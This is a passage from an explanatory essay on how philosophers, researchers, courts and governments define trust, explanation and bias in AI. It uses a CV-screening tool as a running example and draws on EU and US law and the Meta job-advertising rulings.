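The computer scientist Joanna Bryson also concludes that trust does not apply to AI, but for a different reason. In *AI & Global Governance*, Bryson (2018) describes trust as a relationship between peers, in which one believes the other's promises without knowing for certain what the other will do. Bryson argues that AI is not a peer because it is a set of techniques for developing systems. Bryson adds that developers should build AI for accountability, so that people know who is at fault when something goes wrong and do not need trust.

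Many of the replies concern the first premise. Philosophers have not agreed on what separates trust from reliance, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*. On what it calls risk-assessment views, people trust someone whenever they think the risk of relying on them is low, so there is no firm line between trust and reliance. Critics object that such views cannot explain why a friend's broken promise feels different from a broken alarm clock. For the philosopher Katherine Hawley, trusting someone requires only believing that they have a commitment and will meet it, whatever their motive. Her account does not require goodwill, but the commitments involved in the CV tool still belong to people, such as the vendor who signed the contract.

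C. Thi Nguyen's account of trust, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* (2022), does include machines. Nguyen argues that one form of trust is relying on something while putting the question of its reliability out of mind. A climber trusts a rope in this sense by climbing without thinking about whether it will hold. People need this attitude because they cannot check everything they depend on, and many now have it towards search engines and online calendars. Nguyen answers the point about betrayal by arguing that people make such tools part of how they think and act, so a phone can betray them in the way that their own memory can.

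A defender of Ryan could reply that feeling betrayed by a phone is like being angry with a chair, and that the feeling is real but mistaken. People do react socially to machines. Lee and See describe research in which dominant users preferred software that used phrases like "You should definitely do this", while submissive users preferred "Perhaps you should do this". This suggests that people can have a trusting attitude towards software, but it does not show that software can deserve one.

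Much of this dispute is verbal. If "trust₁" requires goodwill or responsibility and "trust₂" is unquestioning reliance, Ryan and Nguyen could agree that a recruiter can trust₂ the CV tool but cannot trust₁ it. Nguyen also warns that people can be gullible about which tools they trust₂. Ryan and Nguyen could still disagree about whether officials should call AI "trustworthy". That depends partly on the factual question of whether the word makes people less likely to blame the vendor.

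Bryson's claim that accountability makes trust unnecessary is harder to accept. Accountability reduces how much people have to take on trust, but doesn't eliminate it. An applicant who knows whom to blame has still lost the interview, and must trust a court or regulator to act.

### Well-placed trust

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that the aim should be well-placed trust rather than more trust. In *Linking Trust to Trustworthiness* (2018), she observes that trust is valuable when people place it in those who are trustworthy and harmful when they do not. Placing trust well therefore includes refusing to trust those who do not deserve it. To judge who deserves trust, people need evidence of honesty, competence and reliability. Polls that report how many people trust an institution are little help with this judgement, because they do not show whether that trust is justified.

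Suppose an employer is considering ten CV tools, of which six are sound and four are faulty. Its managers trust four of the sound tools and one faulty one, so they have judged seven of the ten correctly. After an advertising campaign they trust all ten, which is twice as many as before, but they have judged only six correctly. With reliable test results, they might have trusted the six sound tools and rejected the rest.

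O'Neill also suggests that people can show they deserve trust by making themselves vulnerable in return. In a 2013 talk, O'Neill gave the example of a shop that takes back socks without asking questions. A vendor might do something similar by paying for a person to review any rejection an applicant disputes.

Lee and See divide appropriate trust into three parts:

- **Calibration** is how well the level of trust matches what the system can do. Trust that exceeds this is overtrust, which can lead to misuse, and trust that falls short can lead people to reject a useful system.
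- **Resolution** is how much trust changes when the system's capability changes. If a tool is right 95% of the time for accountants and 60% for designers, but a recruiter's trust hardly differs between them, resolution is poor.
- **Specificity** is whether people trust particular functions of a system or the system as a whole. A recruiter might trust the tool to check certificates but not to judge career gaps.

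Trust can be well calibrated on average and still have poor resolution. The recruiter's trust might match the tool's overall accuracy but be too low for accountants and too high for designers. Calibration also leaves out some of what O'Neill asks for. A recruiter could know a tool's accuracy exactly without knowing whether its vendor is honest about complaints.

### Trust in a contract

Saying that someone trusts an AI system leaves open what they trust it to do. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, answer that all trust in AI is "contractual", meaning that a person believes the system will keep to a particular contract. The contract need not be a legal one. It might be that the CV tool ranks applicants correctly, or that it does not discriminate by race, and people discussing trust should state which one they mean. Their definitions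 are:

- A system is trustworthy to a contract if it is capable of keeping it.
- A person trusts the system to keep the contract if the person believes it is trustworthy in this sense and accepts vulnerability to what it does. Without a perceived risk there is no trust.
- Trust is warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it, and otherwise unwarranted.

Jacovi and colleagues illustrate the third definition with a system that has an attractive interface. Developers with large budgets tend to produce both good interfaces and good models, so a user who trusts the attractive system may be right. But if the interface is why the user trusts the system, the trust is unwarranted even when the system works, because the user would trust it just as much if its predictions got worse.

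A researcher can test this by measuring how much people trust a system, making the system better or worse, and measuring their trust again. Suppose recruiters rate their trust in the CV tool at 6 out of 7, and the vendor then secretly replaces its scores with random numbers. If the recruiters still rate their trust at 6 after a month of use, it had little to do with how well the tool worked.

Jacovi and colleagues distinguish two sources of warranted trust. Intrinsic trust comes from understanding how a system reasons and finding the reasoning acceptable, as when a patient trusts a doctor who cites respectable studies. Extrinsic trust comes from the system's behaviour, as when the patient trusts a doctor with a long record of correct diagnoses. For AI, extrinsic trust is mostly trust in the tests, so the test cases must resemble the cases the system will handle later. The tests of Smart Check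 on past cases did not meet this requirement, because the system's bias changed direction when Amsterdam tried it on new applicants.

*Trust in AI* (2022) argues that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. People can instead collect evidence about a model's behaviour, estimate how likely it is to keep the contract, and use that estimate and the possible consequences to decide how closely a person should supervise it. This works well for contracts that people can test, but less well for faults they have not thought of, such as the pneumonia model assigning lower risk to patients with asthma.

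A contract does not guarantee that trust is well placed. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) points out that someone may believe a system will fulfil its contract for reasons unrelated to how trustworthy it is. The contract itself may also be the wrong one. For example, a vendor may build a tool to rank applicants as past recruiters would have. The tool can fulfil that contract perfectly while marking down everyone who has been ill.

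### The EU's seven requirements

In 2019 the European Commission's expert group listed seven requirements for "trustworthy AI". The middle column gives some of the factors that Jacovi and colleagues list under each, and the last column shows how they apply to the CV tool.

| Requirement | Factors include | Question about the CV tool |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Fundamental rights, human oversight | Can a recruiter overrule a rejection? |
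| Technical robustness and safety | Security, accuracy, reliability, a fallback plan | Does the same CV always get the same score? |
| Privacy and data governance | Data protection, data quality, rules on access | Who can see that an applicant was ill? |
| Transparency | Documentation, explainability, telling people they are dealing with AI | Do applicants know that a tool scored them? |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Avoiding unfair bias, accessibility, feedback from stakeholders | Does the penalty for career gaps exclude disabled people? |
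| Societal and environmental well-being | Sustainability, effects on individuals, society and democracy | What happens to people whom every employer's tool rejects? |
| Accountability | Audits, reporting of harm, weighing of trade-offs, redress | Who puts a wrongful rejection right? |

The list is more useful to a developer than a general appeal for trust, because each entry leads to something someone can check. But it includes both explainability and fairness, so people who disagree about those words will also disagree about whether a tool is trustworthy. It sets no level for any of the seven and no order of priority for when they conflict, although it calls for developers to acknowledge and evaluate trade-offs.

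Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who belonged to the group, called trustworthy AI conceptual nonsense in a 2019 newspaper article, because only people can be trustworthy. This objection is partly met by the list, which includes redress, oversight and reporting. Organisations provide these, so "trustworthy AI" can refer to a tool together with the people who are accountable for it. On that reading, Ryan's objection is mainly to the name.

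The EU AI Act mentions the seven requirements in its preamble as non-binding principles, but its binding rules concern risk. Providers of high-risk systems, such as tools that filter job applications, must reduce the risks to an acceptable level. Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt criticised this approach while the Act was still a proposal. In *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence and the European Union AI Act* (2023), they argue that the EU conflated trustworthiness with the acceptability of risk. After reviewing research on trust in public-sector AI, they concluded that the EU had a simplistic idea of trust and that it was uncertain whether regulation could produce trust as the EU hoped. People might trust systems more or less than those systems deserve.

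People can find a risk acceptable without trusting anyone. Baier's customers, for example, may find the risk of poisoned food acceptable because the guards make it small and they need to eat. Similarly, a vendor might find that its tool wrongly rejects 5% of qualified applicants, where recruiters used to reject 8%, and judge the remaining risk acceptable. That judgement could be reasonable even if the vendor ignored every complaint. It also depends on who makes it, since the applicants, rather than the vendor, lose the interviews.

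In the Act's defence, a law can require tests and records that help people decide whether to trust something, even though it cannot order them to trust it. Laux and colleagues' objection therefore weakens the claim that following the risk rules makes AI trustworthy more than it weakens the rules themselves. That claim matters because one of the Act's stated purposes is to promote the uptake of trustworthy AI, and people who hear "trustworthy" may expect more than an acceptable level of risk.

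### Whether explanations improve trust

Developers often say that explanations will make people trust AI. Atf and Lewis (2025) tested this in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, a meta-analysis combining the results of 90 studies. They found 1,305 records from 2017 to 2024 in three databases and kept the studies that reported the necessary statistics. The average correlation between explainability and trust was 0.196 (95% confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218), where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means that the two rise together perfectly.

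The relationship is therefore weak. Squaring the correlation gives 0.04, so differences in explainability account for about 4% of the differences in trust. Atf and Lewis call the result "moderate" in some places and "weak" in others, but on their scale a correlation from 0.1 to 0.3 is weak.

The studies' results also varied a lot around the average, and about 78% of that variation was more than chance would explain. The true correlation, calculated from the reported spread, probably ranges from near zero in some settings to almost 0.4 in others. This is unsurprising, because the systems studied ranged from simple models to interactive dashboards, and 60 studies measured trust with questionnaires while 30 used methods such as interviews.

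People's trust in a system can depend more on who they think made it than on explanations of how it works. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna in which residents used a tool that calculated their carbon footprints. Detailed explanations of the calculations made little difference. The residents trusted the tool mainly because they believed it was made by researchers rather than a for-profit company.

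To learn whether trust is well placed, which a meta-analysis of trust cannot show, researchers need to give people some wrong advice and see whether they follow it. Gagan Bansal and colleagues did this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021). Participants judged whether reviews were positive or negative, or answered law school admission test questions, with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's advice whether it was right or wrong. People did better with the AI's help than without it, but explanations did not improve their results further.

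In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues reported experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Some could see the model's inputs and weights, while others saw a black box that gave identical predictions. Those who could see inside a model with few inputs were better at guessing what it would predict. But people who could see inside the model were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. This is a problem for supporters of interpretable models, who expect people to find faults by looking inside.

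Following more wrong advice does not always make decisions worse overall. Suppose the CV tool gives 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right, and a recruiter either accepts each one or does the opposite:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Share of recommendations accepted | 70% | 85% |
| Right recommendations accepted | 56 of 80 | 68 of 80 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 14 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
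| Correct decisions in total | 62 | 71 |

The total improves because the tool is usually right, although the recruiter is no better at recognising its mistakes. This result might satisfy an employer, but a recruiter who is there to catch wrongful rejections now catches half as many of the tool's mistakes.

Explanations can help people catch an AI system's mistakes if the explanations make its answers easier to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies with 731 participants who solved mazes with an AI system's help. When a maze was hard and the explanation made the answer much quicker to verify, people followed wrong advice less often. A highlighted path through a maze is easy to check, but telling a recruiter that a career gap lowered an applicant's score does not help the recruiter work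 out whether the applicant would do the job well.

Expertise does not always protect people from unwarranted trust. Jacovi and colleagues cite an experiment by Kaur and colleagues in which even data scientists with some understanding of the mathematics developed such trust. Cynthia Rudin and colleagues, whom Atf and Lewis quote, accept that interpretable models may lead to distrust, and say the purpose of these models is to let users decide whether to trust them. On that view, an explanation succeeds if it makes recruiters abandon a faulty tool, but it would count as a failure in a study that measured only increases in trust.

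### How researchers define trustworthiness

Researchers on AI ethics do not share a definition of trustworthiness either. Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, reviewed papers from AIES and FAccT, two of the main conferences in the field. They found 235 full papers from 2018 to 2025 that used the word "trustworthiness", and kept 43 that did more than mention the need for it. They sorted the definitions and approaches into seven themes:

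- transparency
- benchmarks, audits and compliance
- people's tendency to see AI as human
- ethics, including fairness
- effects on society, regulation and accountability for harm
- justified reliance on a system's technical robustness
- existing models and definitions, including those of Mayer and colleagues, Lee and See, NIST and ISO.

Mehrotra and colleagues see a conflict between the themes of transparency and robustness. A black box with an excellent record may count as trustworthy if trustworthiness depends on the record, but not if it depends on being able to see how the system works. They also compared the 43 papers with the characteristics in an ISO document on trustworthiness. Transparency appeared in 21 papers, and accountability and explainability in 12 each. Safety and reliability, which an engineer might expect to rank higher, appeared in only three each.

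The review found that researchers often confuse measuring trust with measuring trustworthiness. Some ask people how much they trust a system, or count how often they follow its advice, while others measure its accuracy. The faulty tool with the impressive demonstration could score highly on such questionnaires and counts. Of the 43 papers, 34 did not explicitly check their claims about trustworthiness, either against evidence or in realistic use. Surveys were the most common method among the nine that did.

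These figures come from two conferences, and the search would have missed papers on safety or reliability that did not use the word "trustworthiness". The low counts for those subjects therefore show that researchers rarely associate them with the word, not that there is little research on them.

Even with better definitions, users would still depend on vendors for much of their evidence. Mehrotra and colleagues doubt that companies will volunteer signs that their products deserve less trust, because they would lose sales. The vendor of the CV tool knows more than anyone about its mistakes with designers, but has a commercial reason to advertise its record with accountants.

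## What courts and governments mean by explanation and bias

Companies have little incentive to volunteer evidence against their own products, but some laws require them to give reasons to the people their decisions affect, and discrimination law can make them defend those reasons. Judges and officials use "explanation" and "bias" differently from engineers, and the US government has changed what it means by "bias" since 2025.

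### The EU right to an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people extra rights when a company makes a significant decision about them entirely by automated means. They can usually contest the decision, give their own view and ask for a person to step in. They can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The regulation's preamble mentions online recruitment without human intervention, so these rights could help an applicant whom the CV tool rejected before anyone read the application.

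The vendor may have duties as well as the employer. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if another company draws strongly on it.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union set out what "meaningful information" requires. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had weighted certain data about her equally, but the score it sent her indicated very good credit.

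A court in Vienna appointed an expert, who thought that the woman who had been scored needed the formula, her value for each factor and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted her to see a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation.

The judges in Luxembourg began with the word "meaningful". The Dutch and Portuguese versions of the regulation use words that suggest usefulness, the Romanian version suggests relevance, and the Spanish and Polish versions suggest importance. The English and German words can mean either that information is easy to understand or that it has some value. The judges treated these meanings as complementary instead of choosing one, and drew several conclusions:

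- The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to reach the result.
- The person must be able to understand which of their data the company used.
- A complex formula is not enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible.
- A complicated system does not excuse the company from explaining.
- A national court could accept an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result.

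In technical terms, the person is entitled to a faithful explanation of one result. The company does not have to use an interpretable model, and a post hoc explanation could be enough if it reports what actually determined the score. The explanation can be what researchers call a counterfactual, such as "without the career gap, your score would have been 0.73".

Counterfactual explanations leave the employer some choice, since it could truthfully mention the missing year of experience and leave out the gap. But the applicant must also be able to understand which data the tool used, so an explanation that left out the gap would probably not be enough.

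A short explanation is easier to understand than a formula but harder to check. The Vienna court worried that companies could give false explanations if nobody could verify them. Under the ruling, Austria could not keep its rule that generally denied access when a trade secret was at stake. Instead, a company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the applicant may see. The applicant may therefore have to rely on the regulator or court to find out whether an explanation is faithful.

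### The AI Act's right to an explanation

The GDPR right is strongest when no person takes part in the decision. If a recruiter reads the CV, considers the score and then rejects the applicant, the employer can argue that the decision was not solely automated. Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions that people make based on a high-risk system's output, if the decision significantly affects someone who believes it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. *Article 86*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, entitles that person to clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

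The employer, not the vendor, owes this explanation. The employer would have to tell the applicant whether the score decided the outcome or only affected the order in which recruiters read the CVs. Such an explanation partly describes a procedure and partly gives the reasons for one decision. It need not include how the model calculated 0.45. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

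The Act as passed in 2024 made this right available from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 amending law, did not change the right's wording. But the right covers only high-risk systems, so any delay to the rules that decide which systems are high-risk could also delay the right in practice.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

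Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must give the specific, principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. Federal law places no similar general duty on employers that reject job applicants. Regulation B, which implements the Act, does not let a lender say only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The official commentary adds that the reasons must relate to factors the lender actually considered, and that giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of employment" could be enough.

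The commentary describes two acceptable ways to pick the reasons from a scoring system. The lender can find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for all applicants, or below the average for those who only just passed. These comparisons can produce different reasons. Suppose a bank used the CV tool's formula, and the rejected applicant has five years of experience and a gap:

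| Comparison group | Averages in that group | Effect of experience | Effect of the gap | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 4 years; 20% have a gap | 0.4 × (5 − 4) = +0.4 | −1.2 × (1 − 0.2) = −0.96 | Gap |
| Applicants who only just passed | 6 years; 10% have a gap | 0.4 × (5 − 6) = −0.4 | −1.2 × (1 − 0.1) = −1.08 | Gap and experience |

The law therefore calls for a faithful, ranked list of inputs but lets the lender choose the comparison. Under the first method, the applicant would not learn that one more year of experience would have been enough.

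This duty comes from an act of Congress and remained in force after the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator of consumer lending, changed Regulation B in 2026. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* still lists notices of refusal among the regulation's subjects. But a rule of May 2026 removed reasons for refusal from the data that lenders must report about small business loans. Regulators will therefore have less information for comparing those reasons across lenders, but each applicant can still obtain them.

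| Rule | What the person can obtain | Technical sense |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | The procedure and principles actually applied, in plain language | A faithful explanation of one result, possibly a counterfactual |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Disclosure of how people used the system, with the main reasons |
| US credit law | The principal reasons for a refusal | A faithful list of the inputs that counted most |

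None of the three requires an interpretable model or clearly obliges the company to justify its reasons. The applicant might therefore learn that a career gap lowered the score without learning why an employer should count it.

### Direct and indirect discrimination in EU law

Discrimination law can force the employer to give that justification. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse than another person in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic, such as sex, ethnic origin or disability. Indirect discrimination means using an apparently neutral rule that puts people with such a characteristic at a particular disadvantage. *Recruiter of computer?*, by the College voor de Rechten van de Mens (the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights), applies this distinction to hiring algorithms and warns employers that they are responsible if an algorithm discriminates in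 either way.

If the CV tool subtracted points from applicants for being women, that would be direct discrimination, which employers can justify only in narrow circumstances. The penalty for career gaps might be indirect discrimination against disabled people. The employer could defend it by showing that it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Evidence that gaps predict slightly weaker performance might not be enough if a short trial task predicted performance equally well and excluded fewer disabled people.

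A tool can discriminate directly even if sex is not among its inputs. In *Dekker* (1990), the Court of Justice held that refusing to hire a woman because she was pregnant was direct sex discrimination, since only women can be refused for that reason. The ruling did not depend on whether the employer was at fault or whether any men had applied. None had, so a fairness measure that compares men's and women's selection rates could not have been calculated.

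### Disparate treatment and disparate impact in US law

The two US tests resemble the European ones but are not identical. Disparate treatment normally requires proof that the employer meant to treat people differently, whereas direct discrimination in the EU does not. In a disparate-impact case about hiring, the applicant must first show that a practice excludes one group more than another. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt a less discriminatory alternative.

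An employer can be liable for discrimination even when the final results are equal across groups. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of Black candidates for promotion passed a written test, compared with 80% of white candidates. The state later promoted 23% of the Black candidates and 14% of the white ones. The Supreme Court held that this result did not excuse the test, because the law protects each person's opportunity to compete, not only the group's overall result. An employer's job offers could therefore meet a fairness measure while its CV-screening tool discriminated against applicants.

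An employer can also break the law by trying to even out the results. New Haven discarded a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done much better than Black ones. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, because the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have exposed it to a disparate-impact claim.

### Why no fairness formula matches the law

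Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell studied the Court of Justice's discrimination cases in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021). They found that judges decide case by case which groups to compare, how large a disadvantage must be and what evidence proves it. Judges often rely on common sense or the circumstances of the case instead of statistics. Developers therefore cannot take a formula from the case law and program it into a tool.

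The choice of comparison can change the answer completely. Suppose an employer is hiring accountants and designers:

| | Women invited | Men invited |
|---|---|---|
| Accountants | 15 of 100 (15%) | 60 of 400 (15%) |
| Designers | 20 of 400 (5%) | 5 of 100 (5%) |
| Total | 35 of 500 (7%) | 65 of 500 (13%) |

An employer hiring for two jobs, one of them in design, might interview women at about half the rate of men overall, but at the same rate within each job. Wachter and colleagues propose publishing a measure called conditional demographic disparity, which compares groups after dividing people by some factor, here the job they applied for. Judges would still have to decide whether that factor is relevant. They might accept the division if applicants chose freely between the jobs, but not if the employer had steered women towards design.

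In *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* (2021), Wachter and colleagues divide fairness measures into those that preserve existing bias and those that can change it. Measures based on error rates, such as equal opportunity, preserve bias because they treat past labels as correct. Wachter and colleagues argue that EU law aims to reduce inequality in society as well as prevent new discrimination, so an employer that relies on a bias-preserving measure may have to justify the resulting disadvantage.

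Equalising selection rates automatically is also legally risky. In *Kalanke* (1995), the Court of Justice rejected a German rule that automatically preferred equally qualified women in jobs where women were underrepresented. Two years later, in *Marschall*, it accepted a similar rule that let employers consider each man's individual circumstances. A tool that filled equal quotas without such an assessment could therefore discriminate directly while removing an indirect disadvantage.

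### The rulings on Facebook's job advertisements

Two European equality bodies applied these ideas to Facebook. The campaign group Global Witness ran paid Facebook ads for real vacancies from the job site Indeed, using neutral wording and pictures. According to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*, men made up 90.9% of the audience for stereotypically male jobs such as mechanic, and women made up 78.6% of the audience for stereotypically female jobs such as preschool teacher. These figures combine several countries, including France and the Netherlands.

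On 18 February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta, Facebook's owner, had discriminated indirectly on the basis of sex. The complainants' law firm, Prakken d'Oliveira, describes the reasoning in *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*. The experiment was enough to create a presumption of discrimination, which Meta failed to rebut. The Institute also held that Meta had a duty to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and to counteract any it found. It did not require the audience for every advertisement to be half female, or set any other figure.

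The complainants also alleged age discrimination, but the Institute did not find it. Meta admitted using gender among other data, such as interests and location, according to Berty Bannor, a lawyer at the women's rights group that brought the complaint with Global Witness (Anadolu Ajansı, *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, 2026). Meta argued throughout that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it.

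France's Defender of Rights, an independent public watchdog, reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025. It found that the system treated users differently because of their gender and so discriminated indirectly, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). Bannor says the experiment in France produced results similar to the Dutch ones. Anadolu Ajansı reports that the watchdog gave Meta three months to fix the problem. Meta rejected the ruling, and neither body can fine the company.

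When Global Witness made an earlier complaint in the UK, a Facebook spokesperson said that the system is designed to show people the advertisements that will interest them most. Meta also says that it does not let advertisers target job advertisements by gender. Both statements could be true, because the advertiser chooses whom it wants to reach and Facebook's algorithm then determines which of those people see the advertisement.

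Suppose an advertiser pays for 100 views of an advertisement for a mechanic's job, and 10% of men but 2% of women would click on it. An algorithm whose only data on users is their gender would get about ten clicks by showing the advertisement to 100 men, and about six by showing it to 50 men and 50 women. Showing it only to men gets the advertiser more clicks, and the algorithm's predictions may be perfectly accurate, but no woman sees the job, including those who would have applied.

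Meta's defence would be reasonable for shoes or films, where a poor recommendation does little harm. With jobs, people who are not shown an advertisement lose a chance to apply without knowing it. The algorithm also learns from users' clicks, and women cannot click on advertisements it never shows them. Meta and its critics could agree on every figure and still disagree about whether accurate guesses about people's interests justify that lost chance to apply.

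### Changes in US federal policy

On 23 April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to "deprioritize enforcement" of laws and regulations that include disparate-impact liability (quoted in ABA Banking Journal, *CFPB finalizes rule to revise fair lending enforcement*, 2026). The order's stated reasons were that the doctrine leads people to presume discrimination wherever groups have different results, and that employers then have to consider race to avoid lawsuits. *Ricci* gives this argument some support, since New Haven discarded a test to avoid such a lawsuit.

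Supporters of the doctrine reply that discrimination can happen without intent, or without intent that anyone can prove. This matters particularly for AI, because a system can learn a penalty from old recruiting decisions that excludes disabled applicants even if nobody at the vendor intended to exclude them. An employer can also keep a rule with unequal results if it shows that the business needs it, so a difference alone does not decide the case.

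The order could not repeal the disparate-impact doctrine in employment law because Congress wrote it into the Civil Rights Act in 1991. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which investigates complaints of job discrimination, decided to close its pending disparate-impact complaints by the end of September 2025, but people can still sue. In Derek Mobley's case against Workday, the judge dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination in 2024 and let the disparate-impact claims continue.

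Trump's order of 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, uses "bias" in another sense. It requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, and it treats diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as a source of distortion. One of its examples is a model that generated pictures in which the race or sex of historical figures, such as popes and America's founders, was changed. The White House budget office issued instructions in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. The order applies to government purchases, so it does not cover a private employer's CV tool.

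Under this order, a developer's adjustment to reduce bias could itself count as bias. A developer might tell a model to show more women because its pictures of doctors were nearly all men. If the same instruction produces a female fifteenth-century pope, people of any political view can agree that the picture is historically wrong. But a request for a picture of "a doctor" has no single accurate answer. The developer could copy the present share of women among doctors, the share in the training pictures, or an equal split, and would have to defend the choice on grounds other than accuracy. Supporters of the order want public agencies to avoid models that promote a political view. Critics object that officials now have to decide which view is neutral, and that vendors may drop useful corrections to keep government contracts.

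The administration's AI Action Plan, also from July 2025, recommended that NIST remove references to DEI, misinformation and climate change from its voluntary framework for managing AI risks. Removing them would not change discrimination law, but companies that use the framework as a checklist might stop looking for some of the differences that the law still covers.

### The change to lending rules

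In lending, the administration changed the regulation itself. On 22 April 2026 the CFPB removed the "effects test" from Regulation B and declared that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for disparate-impact liability. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* notes that the agency had never taken this position in the regulation's nearly 50-year history. The CFPB received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed. It took effect on 21 July 2026.

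The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics. KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* (2026) reports that the CFPB concluded these words do not refer to an action's effects. On this reading, a lender may use a scoring model that refuses Black applicants more often, as long as it does not refuse them because they are Black. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* warns that courts may not agree.

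The National Urban League, a civil rights organisation, and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued on 29 October 2026. This was the second suit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that opponents argue discrimination persists, sometimes in disguised forms in AI-based financial products, and that the old rule banned only harmful practices with no legitimate business justification. They also cite evidence that lenders refuse mortgages to applicants of colour more often than to white applicants with similar credit scores, incomes and loan sizes.

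That evidence does not show why the lenders refused them, since other relevant facts may differ. But under the old rule, a lender whose model produced such a gap might have had to justify it. Under the new one, the CFPB requires no justification unless somebody shows that the lender treated people differently because of race.

### State laws on algorithmic discrimination

The states also disagree about whether a discriminatory effect is enough to break the law. Since January 2026, Illinois has forbidden employers to use AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect on protected groups, or to use postcodes as a proxy for those groups. A Texas law that took effect on the same day forbids people to develop or deploy AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and under it a disparate impact alone does not prove that intent. If the CV tool's penalty for career gaps unintentionally excluded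 disabled people, the applicant might have a case under the Illinois law but would need evidence of intent under the Texas one.

In December 2025, Trump tried to limit such state laws with an order that set up a group of government lawyers to challenge them. In the order, he singled out a 2024 Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", which had not yet taken effect, and argued that the law might force models to give false results. That argument is strongest when the data are accurate. But a tool trained on recruiters' past invitations may be wrong about which applicants can do the job, so correcting its scores could make them more accurate. An order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration has to persuade a court or Congress.

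New Jersey adopted a detailed rule on disparate impact on 15 December 2025, covering employment, housing and lending. The Mortgage Bankers Association, which represents more than 2,000 companies, sued to block it on 3 September 2026. Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, reports its three main complaints about the rule:

- People challenging a lender may use national or state population figures instead of data on the lender's own applicants.
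- They do not have to show that the gap is large or statistically meaningful.
- The lender must prove that it had no less discriminatory way to reach its goal.

The association concludes that lenders could protect themselves only by taking race into account, which federal law forbids. No judge had ruled on these claims when the suit was reported.

The first complaint raises a real measurement problem. If 20% of a state's residents belong to a group but only 10% of a lender's applicants do, someone using population figures could conclude that the lender refuses members of the group when in fact few of them applied. Data on applicants have the opposite weakness, because they leave out people the lender discouraged from applying. The third complaint concerns who should lose when the evidence is unclear. A lender knows its own model and can test alternatives more easily than a borrower can, which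 is a reason to make the lender prove that no alternative was better. But it can never test every alternative, so an honest lender might still lose.

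## What engineers, affected people and the public mean

Courts and legislators decide what a word means in a particular law, but engineers, job applicants and voters still use it in their own ways. Researchers have studied those uses through interviews, experiments and surveys, and their results depend a good deal on how they ask the question.

### What engineers use explanations for

*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) draws on interviews with about fifty people in about thirty organisations. Around twenty were data scientists who did not yet use explanation tools. Most struggled to find out why a model performed badly on certain inputs, and some hoped explanations would help. The others described how their organisations used explanations. The most common method was to rank inputs by importance, usually with Shapley values, and the most common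 users were engineers checking their own models.

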